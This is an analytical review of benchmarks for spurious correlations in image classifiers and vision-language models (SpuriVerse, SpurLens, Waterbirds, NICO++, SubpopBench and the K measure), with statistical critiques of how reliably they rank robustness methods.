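CounterAnimal covers only animals and their backgrounds. SpuriVerse covers everyday questions about pictures, such as what the weather is like or what a person is doing. Yang, Lee and colleagues describe in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) how they narrowed down the multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
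| All questions | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o could blame a spurious cue for its error | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers agreed | 194 |
| The cue also lowered accuracy in generated pictures | 124 |

A vision-language model may answer that it is raining when a picture shows someone with an umbrella in bright sunshine. Yang and colleagues tested for this kind of error by having GPT-4o write two descriptions of a sunny scene, one with an umbrella and one without. Stable Diffusion then generated ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched. Yang and colleagues kept the question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the umbrella. The benchmark has 124 questions, each with the original picture and the ten generated pictures that contain the misleading cue, for a total of 1,364 items.

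Some questions can pass the last step by chance, because 30 points is a difference of only three pictures. A model with a 50% chance of being right on every picture would show such a drop 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would do so 35% of the time. However, 64% of the questions passed, so most of the cues probably have a real effect.

Only some of these cues are context in the sense used here. Objects that often appear together account for 33% of the cues, and another category covers misleading backgrounds. But in the largest category, at 37%, a model answers about the most eye-catching thing in the picture. Others involve resemblance, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person.

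### Scores on SpuriVerse

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. "Ordinary questions" are random ones from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Real pictures with a cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
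| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model scored below chance on the real pictures. GPT-4o scored low largely because the test included only questions it had already got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, because they show that different models often make the same mistakes.

The gap to ordinary questions overstates the effect of the cues, because questions that GPT-4o got wrong, for whatever reason, are probably harder than average for any model. The generated pictures without the cue would be a better control, but the published comparison leaves them out.

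Warning the models about spurious features helped more than asking them to reason step by step. When the prompt told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the real pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 25.0%. The warning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 37.9% to 51.6%, which is still modest compared with the 40.7% expected from guessing.

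Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained on some of the 124 cues and tested on others, repeating this with five different splits. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Fine-tuning data | Real pictures, new cues | Generated pictures, new cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Real pictures with cues | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
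| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 38.2% | 79.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts, and that it lost 14 points on ordinary questions because shortcuts had been helping it there. But the model may instead have learned to avoid whichever answer first seems likely, since that answer is wrong in all the training pictures with cues. This would also explain why its score rose on new cues and fell on ordinary questions. Testing the fine-tuned model on the matching pictures without the cue would help to tell the two explanations apart, because avoiding the obvious answer would hurt its score there.

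An alternative is to ask a model directly about cues. *MM-SpuBench* (2024) does this with questions on nine types of cue, including backgrounds and co-occurring objects. The model has to choose the feature that best identifies the object. Yang and colleagues object that a model may choose a spurious feature and still use the core feature to recognize the object.

### Results for a 2026 model

*SpurLens* reports the most recent scores on natural photographs, including those of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from February 2026. GPT-4 suggests cues for an object, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each cue. The model being tested then answers yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present in the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking. For each object, the published figures use the cue that makes the largest difference.

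| Photographs | Object present: "yes" with cue | "Yes" without cue | Object absent: "yes" with cue | "Yes" without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Hard ImageNet | 98.0% | 88.2% | not tested | not tested |

Qwen3.5-9B misses objects more often when the things that usually appear with them are missing, and more often reports absent objects when those things are in view. The size of the effect is less certain. With 50 photographs at each end of the ranking, the difference for one ImageNet class has a standard error of about six points, so picking the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect. The figures also can't be used to compare models, as *SpurLens* acknowledges, because the chosen cue can differ from model to model.

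The false detections on COCO are the most reliable evidence. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a picture from another class that shows a bird feeder may also contain an unlabeled hummingbird, and "yes" would then be correct. COCO's annotators checked each picture for 80 kinds of object, and the study left out three kinds that they often missed.

Better instructions did not remove the effect in three older models. On Hard ImageNet, Qwen2-VL found 98.1% of the objects when the cue was present and 91.9% when it was absent. When the prompt named the strongest cue, the figures were 97.0% and 88.9%, so the gap grew slightly, from 6.2 to 8.1 percentage points. A simple classifier trained only on features from the image network had a gap of about the same size, so at least part of the problem arises before the language model processes the picture.

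No scores on CounterAnimal or SpuriVerse seem to be available for the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown how much they have improved. High scores on general tests would not show this because, as *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, they don't separate answers based on the object from answers based on the background. New tests are moving away from photographs. STRANGE-Bench, from *Stranger Things* (2026), uses generated scenes because it includes pairs of objects that never appear together in natural data.

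## Are these benchmarks harder than Waterbirds?

Using natural photographs does not by itself make a benchmark harder than Waterbirds. SubpopBench offers the most direct comparison, because Yang and colleagues tuned networks by the same procedure on all of its datasets. When they trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM and no attribute labels, worst-group accuracy was 69.1% on Waterbirds and 82.1% on MetaShift, so MetaShift's real photographs were easier. Accuracy was 76.8% on a task based on ImageNet-9 and 35.0% on NICO++.

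| Benchmark | Classes | Groups | Smallest training group | Pairs without training images | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 56 (1.2%) | 0 | 83.1% | 69.1% |
| MetaShift | 2 | 4 | 196 (8.6%) | 0 | 89.3% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet-9 | 9 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| NICO++ | 60 | 360 | 0 | 23 | 84.0% | 35.0% |

The average column weights every group equally. It comes from separate runs in which Yang and colleagues used test scores to choose the settings, so it may be slightly too high. By this average, NICO++ is no harder than Waterbirds, even though it has 60 classes instead of two. Its low worst-group score must come from a small number of its 360 groups.

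For ImageNet-9, Yang and colleagues trained on the original images but tested on the composite images of Mixed-Rand, so the task does not test models on natural photographs. They had no labels for the backgrounds, so the "worst group" is the worst of the nine classes. Each class contains many backgrounds, and a model can fail on one of them and still have a high class average.

The choice of pretrained network can also change which benchmark is harder. When Yang and colleagues started from OpenAI's CLIP version of ViT-B, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 26.5% on Waterbirds and 33.3% on NICO++. With the SWAG version, the figures were 82.7% and 50.0%.

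### Four types of shift

To explain why some datasets are harder than others, Yang and colleagues divide an image $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and an attribute $a$, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of class $y$ into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

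The left factor is the evidence from the object itself, which Yang and colleagues assume is the same in training and testing. The middle factor is the evidence from the context, and $P(y)$ is how common the class is. A network can learn the last two from the proportions of the training set and then be wrong when those proportions change.

Waterbirds shows how much the last two factors can matter. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of its training images, and only 5.0% of the waterbirds have a land background, compared with 74.1% of all the training images. From a land background alone, a network that has learned these proportions would give "waterbird" a probability of 0.232 × 0.050/0.741, or 1.6%. If the two classes were the same size and 95% of each still had the matching background, that probability would be 5%. The correlation is therefore the main problem, and the class imbalance makes it worse.

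Yang and colleagues define four basic types of shift by what is uneven in the training data. In all four, the test set is balanced or includes what the training data lacked.

| Type | Condition in training | Image benchmarks where they find it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$: a context is far more common with one class than overall | Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift |
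| Attribute imbalance | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$: one context is far more common than another | Waterbirds, NICO++ |
| Class imbalance | $P(y) \gg P(y')$: one class is far more common than another | Waterbirds, CelebA, NICO++ |
| Attribute generalization | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$: a class never appears in a context | ImageNet-9, NICO++ |

CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other colors, and the attribute is the person's recorded gender. ERM's worst-group accuracy on it was 57.6%.

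*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) still uses these categories. It evaluates a new method on nine of SubpopBench's datasets with the same splits, and describes attribute generalization as encountering attribute values that were absent from training. The NICO++ task is milder, since only certain pairs of object and context are missing from training.

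The framework explains much of the gap between MetaShift and Waterbirds. MetaShift has a weaker spurious correlation, nearly balanced classes and more than three times as many training images in its smallest group. Liang and Zou found that shrinking the minority groups in their own indoor and outdoor test made the same kind of photographs much harder to classify. Spawrious, which is not in SubpopBench, ranges from easier than Waterbirds to much harder, depending on which breeds are paired with which backgrounds.

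The strength of the correlation predicts difficulty poorly. CelebA and MetaShift have almost the same normalized mutual information between class and attribute (0.11 and 0.13), but ERM's worst-group accuracy is 24.5 points lower on CelebA. One likely reason is that CelebA's smallest group has only 0.9% of the training images. A group that small has little effect on the mutual information but can determine the worst-group score. Yang and colleagues also note that their measure does not account for how easily a network can detect the attribute in the image.

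### The lowest of 360 scores

NICO++ has a weaker correlation than Waterbirds, CelebA or MetaShift, but a lower worst-group accuracy than any of them, in large part because of how the score is calculated. According to *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), which uses the same data, 337 of the 360 groups have training images, and therefore the full 50 test images each. Those groups account for 337 × 50 = 16,850 of the 17,483 test images. The other 23 groups share the remaining 633, averaging about 28 each.

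We can tell from the published scores that at least some of the worst groups are incomplete. A full group has 50 images, so its accuracy must be a multiple of 2%. But Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracies on NICO++ of 33.3% for two training methods and 25.0% for a third, each with a spread of 0.0 over three runs. A full group can't have either score, so the worst group in all these runs must have been one of the 23 without training images.

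Some of these groups are probably tiny. Yang and colleagues also ran ERM and JTT on NICO++ with 11 pretrained networks. Without attribute labels, 16 of the 22 worst-group scores are exactly 30%, 40% or 50%, and four more are 33.3%. Full groups would also produce scores such as 32%, 36% and 38%, but no such scores appear. Groups of about 10 or 12 images would explain the pattern, since 4 out of 10 is 40% and 4 out of 12 is 33.3%. In a group of 12, one picture changes the score by more than eight points, about twice the reported spread of 4.1 points for ERM's score of 35.0%.

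Taking the minimum over many groups also lowers the score by chance. If $F_g(t)$ is the probability that group $g$ scores $t$ or less, and the groups' errors are independent, then

$$P\left(\min_g \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_g \le t\right) = 1 - \prod_g \left(1 - F_g(t)\right),$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_g$ is the measured accuracy on group $g$. Each extra group adds another chance of a low score.

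Suppose a network's true accuracy on every group is 84.5%, ERM's overall average on NICO++. With four groups of 642 test images each, the lowest measured group accuracy would be about 83% on average. With 360 groups of 50 images each, it would be about 68%, so sampling noise alone would produce a gap of more than 16 points between the average and the worst group.

Some groups must be harder than average, because chance alone would not bring the score down to 35%. A group of 12 images with a true accuracy of 84.5% would score 33.3% or less only about once in 11,000 tries. But the true accuracy on the harder groups may be higher than 35%. Suppose ten of the incomplete groups have 12 test images each, and the network's true accuracy is 60% on all of them. Each group has a 5.7% chance of scoring 33.3% or less, so the chance that at least one does is 45%. The lowest of the ten scores would average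 about 38%.

ERM's accuracy also varies no more between groups on NICO++ than on Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues found a standard deviation of 11.1 points on NICO++ and 12.7 on Waterbirds, and the NICO++ figure includes more random variation because its test groups are much smaller. The same variation produces a much lower minimum accuracy across the 360 groups of NICO++ than across the four of Waterbirds.

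A better summary for NICO++ would be the average over the worst tenth of the groups, or a minimum that leaves out groups with fewer than 50 test images. Either would still reveal weak groups but depend less on a few images.

### K: how much does the correlation contribute?

A low score can have many causes, so Bell and colleagues proposed a measure, $K$, of how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from its spurious correlation. They argue that this depends not only on how often the class and the attribute occur together, which is all that mutual information captures, but also on how easily a network can detect the attribute and how hard the class is to learn.

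To calculate $K$, they train the same network twice. One version uses ERM. The other uses reweighting, with each training image weighted by

$$w_i = \frac{N}{N_{a_i,y_i}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and $N_{a_i,y_i}$ is the size of the image's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a landbird on land gets 1.4. Mistakes on the rare birds become so costly that the network gains much less from using the background. $K$ then compares how well the two versions predict the labels of the worst test group:

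$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

$X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}$ are the images and labels of that group, $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the reweighted network and $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is the ordinary (ERM) one. Suppose the ERM network gives the correct label a probability of 20% for a typical waterbird on land, and the reweighted network gives it 75%. The ratio is 3.75 and its natural logarithm is 1.32, which is the published value for Waterbirds. This reading assumes that $K$ is an average per image, which seems likely given the size of the published values.

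| Benchmark | Normalized mutual information | $K$ | ERM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.11 | 2.39 | 57.6% |
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 1.32 | 69.1% |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.18 | 82.1% |
| ImageNet-9 | Not available | −0.01 | 76.8% |
| NICO++ | 0.04 | −0.47 | 35.0% |

A high $K$ means that the reweighted network does much better than the ERM network on the worst group, so the correlation was probably hurting the ERM network's performance. A value near zero means that reweighting makes little difference, and a negative value means that it makes the predictions worse. On this measure, context adds less difficulty in each of the three newer benchmarks than it does in Waterbirds.

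Bell and colleagues checked $K$ by editing existing datasets. It rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA. In Waterbirds, it fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise or replaced them with plain gray, and it rose when they added noise to the birds, which made the background relatively more useful. Editing the pictures doesn't change mutual information, because it depends only on the labels.

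They also built two new datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds puts the birds on urban and rural scenes instead of water and land, and its $K$ is again 1.32. In the other dataset, the task is to tell animals from plants, and the attribute is the continent (Asia or Europe). The class and the continent are as strongly linked as the bird and the background in Waterbirds, but a simple classifier could not identify the continent better than chance, and the dataset's $K$ is only 0.22. This is the most convincing of the checks, because the group sizes stay the same and only the usefulness of the cue changes. MetaShift's $K$ is even lower, at 0.18, so the indoor and outdoor settings contribute little to that version's difficulty.

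The values of $K$ also changed little when Bell and colleagues used GroupDRO instead of reweighting, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two versions across datasets. Correlations were also above 0.9 when they changed the learning rate or batch size, though they left NICO++ out of the batch-size test because training on it was unstable.

### Where K can mislead

$K$ requires attribute labels, which ImageNet-9 lacks, so the reweighting uses only the classes. The nine classes have equal numbers of training images, so every image gets the same weight and the "reweighted" network is another ERM network. The $K$ of −0.01 was therefore bound to be close to zero and is no evidence about the backgrounds. The background swaps by Xiao and colleagues are good evidence that the backgrounds matter.

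Wrong attribute labels also make $K$ less sensitive to the correlation, as Bell and colleagues found when they flipped some of the labels at random. A low $K$ could therefore mean that the context is harmless or that its labels are poor.

The value for NICO++ is doubtful for another reason. Reweighting cannot upweight the 23 pairs that have no training images, and the worst test group is often one of them. It also gives extreme weights to pairs with very few images. An image from a pair with ten training images would count 81 times as much as one from the largest pair, which has 811. The negative $K$ may mostly show that reweighting suits NICO++ badly, and it does not mean that context helps the network on the worst group.

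$K$ also depends on the network. Bell and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for all the image datasets, and a network that represents objects better might rely less on the background and produce a lower $K$. They warn against comparing $K$ between image and text datasets, because they used a language model for the text.

Another weakness is that weighting by group also evens out the classes, so $K$ can be high because of class imbalance alone. For example, about 90% of the training images in CheXpert, a SubpopBench dataset of chest X-rays with race and gender as the attributes, belong to one class. Its classes and attributes are almost unrelated (normalized mutual information below 0.001), but its $K$ is 1.35, slightly above that of Waterbirds.

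SubpopBench's results help to separate the two effects, because Yang and colleagues tried reweighting both with and without attribute labels. Without attribute labels, reweighting balances only the classes. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each version gained over ERM under the same conditions.

| Benchmark | Weighted by class | Weighted by group | $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +2.8 | +17.8 | 1.32 |
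| CelebA | +12.0 | +27.1 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | +32.0 | +25.5 | 1.35 |
| MetaShift | +1.0 | +3.0 | 0.18 |
| NICO++ | −10.0 | +4.3 | −0.47 |

On CheXpert, balancing the classes provides all the gain, so its high $K$ comes from class imbalance. On Waterbirds, balancing provides very little of it, and most of the gain requires knowing the background. CelebA falls between the two. On MetaShift, there is little to gain either way. The changes on NICO++ are too uncertain to interpret, since one or two pictures could produce them. Weighting by group also raised accuracy on NICO++ while $K$ was negative, perhaps because Bell and colleagues trained and tuned their networks differently.

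A low worst-group score is thus weak evidence that a network relies on context. NICO++ has by far the lowest score of the four benchmarks compared at the start, but its context is barely related to the class, and its score depends heavily on tiny groups. Waterbirds has a higher score, and much more of its difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. SubpopBench's version of MetaShift is easier in both respects. For ImageNet-9, only the background swaps measure how much context matters, because neither the worst-class score nor $K$ isolates its effect.

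## Do methods rank in the same order on different benchmarks?

Methods rank in a similar order on some benchmarks but not on others, and published scores exaggerate the disagreement. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. That reversal appears in the scores they used but not in another table from the same study.

### Nineteen methods on five benchmarks

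Bell and colleagues took the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for SubpopBench and correlated them across methods. A correlation near 1 means that methods with high scores on one benchmark also have high scores on the other, and a negative one means that they tend to have low scores there. The published scores of 19 methods give these correlations:

| | CelebA | MetaShift | ImageNet-9 | NICO++ |
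|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.38 | 0.40 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| CelebA | | 0.40 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| MetaShift | | | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet-9 | | | | 0.37 |

DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, scored highest on Waterbirds (91.0%) and second lowest on NICO++ (23.7%). Bell and colleagues argue that saturation can't explain the difference in ranking, because the methods' scores vary by about the same amount on both benchmarks. They found similar differences in WILDS, another collection of benchmarks.

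The benchmarks clearly don't agree strongly, but the evidence that any two of them disagree is weak. None of the ten correlations differs from zero at the usual 5% level, which with 19 methods requires a correlation above about 0.46 or below about −0.46. The negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ depends on DFR. Without DFR, the correlation is 0.18. Even with DFR, comparing the methods' ranks instead of their scores gives a correlation of about 0.16.

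### Group labels can reverse the result

SubpopBench has three sets of results, which differ in the attribute labels the methods receive. Bell and colleagues used the set with labels in both training and validation. Yang and colleagues present those results in an appendix as a best case, and they chose each method's settings by its test scores. Their main table covers the case without attribute labels, where methods that normally balance groups can balance only classes.

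The table compares the two cases. Mixup trains on blends of random pairs of images, while LISA chooses the pairs by class and attribute. CRT (classifier retraining) retrains the last layer on balanced samples, and ReWeightCRT does this with weights instead of balanced sampling.

| Method | Waterbirds, no labels | NICO++, no labels | Waterbirds, with labels | NICO++, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
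| ERM | 69.1% | 35.0% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 30.0% | 78.2% | 42.7% |
| LISA | 77.5% | 30.0% | 88.7% | 42.7% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 33.3% | 79.7% | 43.3% |
| ReWeightCRT | 76.3% | 33.3% | 78.4% | 23.3% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 38.0% | 91.0% | 23.7% |

Without labels, DFR is the best of 17 methods on both Waterbirds and NICO++, and the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.39. Removing DFR changes the correlation to −0.12. In both cases, a single method determines whether the benchmarks seem to rank methods similarly.

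The labels themselves seem to harm DFR on NICO++. Yang and colleagues also ran DFR on 11 pretrained networks with and without the labels, this time choosing the settings on validation data in both cases. Adding the labels lowered worst-group accuracy on NICO++ for ten networks and left it unchanged for the other. On Waterbirds, the labels changed worst-group accuracy by at most three points.

One possible reason is that the balanced set is small. DFR retrains on validation images, and the 23 class-context pairs missing from training average only about 13 validation images each. If DFR takes equal numbers from all 360 pairs, the smallest pair limits how many it can use. Five images per pair, for example, would give it only 30 per class, compared with about 145 in the whole validation set. That would also explain why DFR's average over all the groups was 75.3%, almost nine points below ERM's.

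However, the main table may be too favorable to DFR on NICO++, where DFR leads ERM by three points but each score has a published spread of about four. DFR without labels beat ERM on Waterbirds with all 11 pretrained networks, but on NICO++ it won with three, tied with two and lost with six. So DFR's large advantage on Waterbirds doesn't carry over to NICO++, although its second-worst rank on NICO++ depends on the labels.

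Bell and colleagues also ran the methods again themselves, with the attribute labels available. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. These are the winners in all three sets of results:

| Benchmark | Yang and colleagues, no labels | Yang and colleagues, with labels | Bell and colleagues, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | DFR, 89.0% | DFR, 91.0% | LISA, 87.0% |
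| CelebA | Resampling, 74.1% | DFR, 90.4% | DFR, 87.8% |
| MetaShift | ReWeightCRT, 85.1% | MMD, 85.9% | Resampling, 80.0% |
| ImageNet-9 | CRT, 78.2% | Mixup, 82.4% | CRT, 78.2% |
| NICO++ | DFR, 38.0% | CRT, 43.3% | Focal loss, 37.8% |

Focal loss, the new winner on NICO++, gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well. No benchmark has the same winner in all three columns. Individual scores also changed a lot between the two sets of runs with labels. LISA scored 84.1% in one and 72.3% in the other on MetaShift, while resampling scored 77.7% and 85.6% on Waterbirds. The best method can therefore differ between two studies of the same benchmark, so a different winner on another benchmark is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure different things.

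### How much of the order is noise?

A ranking is informative only if the differences between methods are larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same method. Yang and colleagues ran each method three times after tuning. They describe the published ± values as standard deviations, but the values match standard errors of the three-run average. For example, GroupDRO's 37.8 ± 1.8 on NICO++ fits runs of 33.3%, 40% and 40%, which have a standard deviation of 3.1 and a standard error of 1.8.

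The table uses the scores with attribute labels. The last column is the median over the 19 methods.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation between methods | Typical standard error of a method's score |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 17.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Waterbirds | 6.3 points | 0.7 points |
| NICO++ | 5.8 points | 1.4 points |
| MetaShift | 2.9 points | 0.4 points |
| ImageNet-9 | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

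By this comparison, every benchmark can separate at least the best methods from the worst. On MetaShift, though, much of the spread comes from one method, LfF (learning from failure), which scored 73.1%. LfF trains a deliberately biased network to find the images that a second network should concentrate on. The other 18 methods scored between 81.0% and 85.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

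The worst group on MetaShift is also small. Scores such as 83.1% and 84.6%, each the same in all three runs, are consistent with a group of 65 test photographs (54 and 55 correct). If so, each photograph changes the score by 1.5 points, and about three photographs separate the best of the 18 methods from the worst. The table's standard errors measure only variation between training runs, and a new set of 65 photographs could easily change the order.

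NICO++ has a similar problem. Most of the spread in its scores comes from three methods (DFR, ReWeightCRT and LfF), and the other 16 have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. With the labels, CRT came first and ReWeightCRT came last, 20 points lower, although the two differ only in how they balance the data. Averaged over all the groups, they scored 84.7% and 84.3%. In the rerun by Bell and colleagues, focal loss scored highest at 37.8%, while resampling scored 35.6% and GroupDRO 33.3%. Those averages are consistent with three runs per method, each scoring either 33.3% or 40%, so a single run may have decided first place.

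On ImageNet-9, how the settings are chosen affects scores by more than most gaps between methods. ERM scored 81.0% when Yang and colleagues chose settings by test score and 76.8% when they chose them by validation score. ImageNet-9 has no attribute labels, so labels can't explain the change.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations. The first is that ERM must fail on some groups, which they measure by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups. The second, discriminative power, is that different methods must get different worst-group scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of those scores across methods, as in the table above.

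The third requirement is convergent validity. A benchmark should agree most with others that test the same thing, which here means benchmarks with a similar $K$ (the measure of how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty). Let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation between the methods' scores on benchmarks $i$ and $j$. For each benchmark $i$, Bell and colleagues fit a line through its correlations with the others:

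$$r_{ij} \approx a_i - b_i\,\lvert K_i - K_j\rvert.$$

The slope $b_i$ is the score for convergent validity. A slope of 0.41 means the expected correlation drops by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$. If the slope is near zero, similarity in $K$ does not predict agreement.

| Benchmark | ERM's spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
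| Citybirds | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| MetaShift | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Animals and plants | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-9 fails all three tests and that the animals-and-plants dataset fails only the third. They built the animals-and-plants dataset around a cue that networks can hardly detect, so its result is reassuring. Waterbirds, Citybirds, CelebA, MetaShift and NICO++ pass.

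MetaShift's pass is doubtful. The tests have no fixed thresholds, and MetaShift's $K$ and spread across methods nearly match those of the animals-and-plants dataset, which does not pass. ERM's accuracy varies more across MetaShift's groups (9.8 points against 6.5), but both datasets pass that test. The verdicts differ only because MetaShift has a higher slope, which comes from a few noisy correlations. NICO++ also passes, although its worst-group score and $K$ depend heavily on the pairs without training images.

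The verdict on ImageNet-9 is partly due to its missing background labels. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, ERM scored 81.0% on the worst class and 88.4% on average. This implies a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points across the nine classes, so the figure of 0.7 cannot be the spread between classes. Without background labels, it can't be the spread between backgrounds either. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their first two tests need well-defined groups. It is fair to conclude that SubpopBench's version of ImageNet-9 is a poor benchmark for ranking methods, but backgrounds may still reduce accuracy on it.

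The correlations in the first table partly support the idea behind convergent validity. Waterbirds correlates more strongly with CelebA and MetaShift than with ImageNet-9 and NICO++, which are farther from it in $K$. But CelebA and MetaShift differ by 2.2 in $K$ and still have a correlation of 0.40, as high as any in the table.

### Why a method can help on one benchmark and not another

Methods correct different faults in the training data, so their rankings are likely to differ somewhat between benchmarks. Yang and colleagues tested this by training the feature layers and the last layer separately, using ordinary training, balanced sampling or reweighting for each, and comparing the results with ERM. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy, in points, for each main type of shift. The averages also include text and medical datasets.

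| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature layers | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helps when the network has already learned what the object looks like but gives too much weight to the context or to the more common class. This fits DFR's success on Waterbirds. Balancing does not help when the training data lack a combination of object and context, because there are no examples of it to emphasize. DFR partly avoids this problem on NICO++, since the validation images it retrains on include the missing combinations, but it still gained little or nothing there.

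Removing the counterexamples (the two minority groups) from the Waterbirds training set can by itself reverse the order of the methods. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, DFR ranked first, GroupDRO second and ERM third on the full training set, but ERM ranked first and DFR last without those groups. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the task, test images and network stayed the same.

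IRM, CORAL and MMD need several environments to compare, and ImageNet-9 has no labels to define them. IRM and MMD both scored within 0.3 points of ERM there. When labels were available, MMD was the best of the 19 methods on MetaShift, at 85.9%, but the worst on CelebA, at 24.4%, 38 points below ERM. This reversal is larger than DFR's and far larger than the variation between runs. It's unclear why MMD did so badly on CelebA, especially as it beat ERM by almost 15 points on Waterbirds, where the correlation is stronger.

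Balancing the classes has no effect on ImageNet-9 because they are already balanced. Two forms of reweighting and a related class-balanced loss all scored 76.8% in the main table, the same as ERM. Such ties reduce the spread that Bell and colleagues use to measure discriminative power.

Some results are consistent across benchmarks. In the SubpopBench scores, when labels were available, reweighting equaled or beat GroupDRO on all five benchmarks, with a tie on MetaShift. Bell and colleagues found that CRT, reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO had high median scores and little variation across benchmarks.

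### Nine methods on SpuCoAnimals

Joshi and colleagues also compare methods on benchmarks that all have a deliberate spurious correlation and some training images in every group. JTT, SPARE and EIIL infer the groups. SSA uses group labels on the validation images to predict the groups in the training set. Group balancing and PDE (progressive data expansion) need group labels on the training images. PDE starts with a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest.

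All the figures are worst-group accuracies except those in the last column.

| Method | Group labels used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoAnimals, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 75.8% |
| JTT | None | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 83.6% |
| SPARE | None | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 76.5% |
| EIIL | None | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 77.3% |
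| SSA | Validation set | 85.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| DFR | Validation set | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 80.0% |
| GroupDRO | Training set | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 75.1% |
| Group balancing | Training set | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 79.1% |
| PDE | Training set | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 78.7% |

Methods rank fairly similarly on Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The main exception is SPARE, which is first on Waterbirds but seventh on SpuCoAnimals. Without SPARE, the correlation rises to 0.83. Pretraining may contribute to the difference in rankings, because Joshi and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for Waterbirds and one pretrained with CLIP for SpuCoAnimals.

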